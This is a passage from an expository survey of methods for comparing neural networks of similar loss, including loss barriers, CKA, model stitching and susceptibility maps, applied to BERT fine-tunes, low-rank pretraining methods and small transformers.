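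Reordering is less of a problem for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, because their units start in the same order. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared such models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They used the 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned, which differed greatly in how much they relied on lexical overlap, and chose the five that handled the misleading pairs best and the five that handled them worst. Along the straight line between two models' weights, loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low if both models were good or both were bad, but rose if one was good and the other bad. An algorithm that looks for reordered units found that the models' units already lined up.

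For the full set of models, Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure called the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss along a line is 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0 at equally spaced points. The ordinary barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.3, because the loss rises from 0.6 to 0.9 between the two low points.

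They sorted the BERTs into two clusters by this gap, using only ordinary MNLI examples. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the lexical-overlap test, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. Sharpness predicted the same scores much less accurately. This is good evidence that the loss around two models can show whether they follow different rules, but a researcher would still have to test at least one model from each cluster to find out which follows the better rule.

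However, the two clusters differed slightly on familiar data, with average MNLI accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9% and a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points in each cluster. The ordinary test scores therefore already contained some of the information in the barriers. Plain distance between the weights also separated the models well, which is possible here because the models shared a starting point. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, they found barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

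The barrier also exists only on the straight line. Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between a good BERT and a bad one along which loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant, although performance on the lexical-overlap test became poor along the way. The good and bad models therefore belong to one connected region of nearly equal loss, which also contains many models that rely on the shortcut.

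### Comparing internal vectors

Another approach gives two networks the same text and compares their activations, which are the internal vectors they produce. A common score for this is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Put one network's activations in a table, X, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and the other's in a table, Y. Subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

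where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. If each network has only one coordinate, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between them. In general, it runs from 0 for unrelated activations to 1 for a perfect match. Reordering the units, rotating the coordinate system or multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it avoids the problem that reordering causes for barriers.

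But two networks can contain the same information and still have a CKA below 1. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one network, and the other network has the same vectors with the first coordinate tripled. Their CKA is 40/51.2, or 0.78, even though the next layer could undo the stretch by dividing that coordinate by three. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with exactly the same predictions can differ by a linear map of this kind, so a score below 1 doesn't show that two models behave differently.

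*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) applied CKA to the ten of McCoy and colleagues' BERTs that scored best on the lexical-overlap test and the ten that scored worst. It also used stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. If the combined model still works, the later layers can use what the early ones produce.

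When Brown and colleagues stitched two models together in the first three quarters of the network, accuracy barely fell, whichever models they joined. After that point, joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples considerably, while joining two models from the same group still had little effect. CKA separated the groups in the same late layers. The copies therefore seem to share most of their processing and differ in how they use it at the end. Barriers don't show where models differ, because they mix all the layers at once. Brown and colleagues already knew which models belonged to which group, though, and did not try to sort unknown models.

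CKA can also reveal differences that have no known effect on behaviour. Brown and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family and found that the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were unusually different from those of every other model with at least a billion parameters. Yet perplexity and benchmark results improved steadily with size across the family. Some of the 2.8-billion-parameter model's design choices depart from the family's pattern, which may explain its unusual activations.

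### Five ways to save memory

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used both barriers and CKA to compare low-rank pretraining methods with ordinary training, in models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. Low-rank methods save memory by replacing large tables of numbers with products of smaller ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 table holds a million numbers, but a 1,000 × 128 table and a 128 × 1,000 table together hold only 256,000. GaLore and Fira apply this to the optimizer's records, CoLA and SLTrain to the weights, and ReLoRA to temporary additions that it periodically merges into the weights.

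The losses were generally not matched. At 350 million parameters, perplexity ranged from 17.4 for Fira to 30.0 for ReLoRA, a difference in loss of 0.54 nats. But CoLA had a perplexity of 19.58 and ordinary training had 19.43, a difference in loss of only 0.008 nats, so these two models are the most useful pair for studying equal loss.

The average cosine similarity between the activations of CoLA and the ordinary model was about zero in every layer, so the vectors pointed in unrelated directions. A difference in coordinate systems could be enough to produce this, and nothing in CoLA's design makes it use the same one as the ordinary model. The models also differed on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, where CoLA scored 55.5 and the ordinary model 45.4. On the other ten tests the gap was at most 5.2 points, and neither model was always ahead.

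The internal difference may not have caused the gap in reading. Each method was run only once, and another seed might have given a different gap. Scores on ReCoRD also varied erratically between methods. SLTrain scored 52.2 despite having a higher loss than either model in the pair, while Fira scored only 47.0 with the lowest loss of all.

The barriers between methods were large, about 2 to 8 nats, and grew during training. Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that the methods reach distinct regions of the loss landscape. (They left out CoLA because its weights can't be converted to the ordinary form.) However, their procedure did not match up reordered units or rotated coordinates, and they did not repeat ordinary training with a new seed to see how large a barrier that alone would produce. The barriers also did not track model quality. ReLoRA had the second-lowest barrier to ordinary training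 but by far the worst perplexity.

Similarity of activations was no better a guide to quality. Shivagunde and colleagues name ReLoRA in their conclusion as the method whose activations stay closest to those of ordinary training, but they name GaLore in their abstract. The result also depends on which layers are compared. Fira was among the furthest from ordinary training on average over all layers but the second closest in the last layer. For these models, barriers and activations show how the methods differ internally, but not which differences affect what the models can do.

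Shivagunde and colleagues tested whether such measures help predict benchmark scores. They fitted a formula to 90 checkpoints and tested it on sizes or methods they had left out.

| Information used | Correlation with scores, new size | Correlation with scores, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight internal measures | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Loss and the eight measures | 0.913 | 0.895 |

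Loss provided most of the predictive power, and the internal measures added a little. Even that small gain may be overstated, because Shivagunde and colleagues chose the eight measures for their consistent relationship with benchmark scores at all three sizes, including the size they later treated as new.

One of the eight was the average CKA with ordinary training, and higher similarity went with lower scores. This probably reflects the stage of training rather than a benefit from differing from an ordinary model. The checkpoints came from different stages, and as training continued the models became both better at the tests and less like the ordinary model.

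### Structure that seeds share

Runs can also look more different than they are. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They described each token in its context by 16 numbers, called susceptibilities, one for each head. To estimate one, they make many small variations to the head's weights and record how much each variation changes the average loss, and how much more or less than that average it changes the loss on the token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. It is negative if variations that raise the average loss tend to raise the token's loss even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

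They then used a standard algorithm, UMAP, to draw a flat map in which tokens with similar susceptibilities lie close together. In all four runs, the same kinds of token ended up in similar places. Word endings lay along one side, for example, and repeated phrases along the other. This split appeared as the models developed induction heads, which continue a phrase by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. In the maps, Wang and colleagues also found a structure they had not known about, which seems to count the preceding spaces.

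Different heads did this work in different runs. For example, head 6 finds repeated phrases in one run and head 3 does so in another. This difference is unimportant because heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the network's output. Matching heads by number would have made the four networks look different, but the maps suggest that they share one organisation with the heads in a different order.

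The evidence for this shared organisation is mostly visual, and UMAP can distort large distances. Much of the similarity may also come from a very general distinction between tokens. In the run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, one direction accounted for 95% of the variation in susceptibilities at the end of training, and it mainly separated tokens that most heads support from tokens that most heads work against. Four models trained on the same kind of text could easily share that distinction and still differ in rarer cases. The maps compare how the networks respond to changes in their weights on familiar text, with no accompanying test on unfamiliar text. They therefore can't rule out differences like those between the BERTs, which shared most of their processing and differed only in the last few layers.
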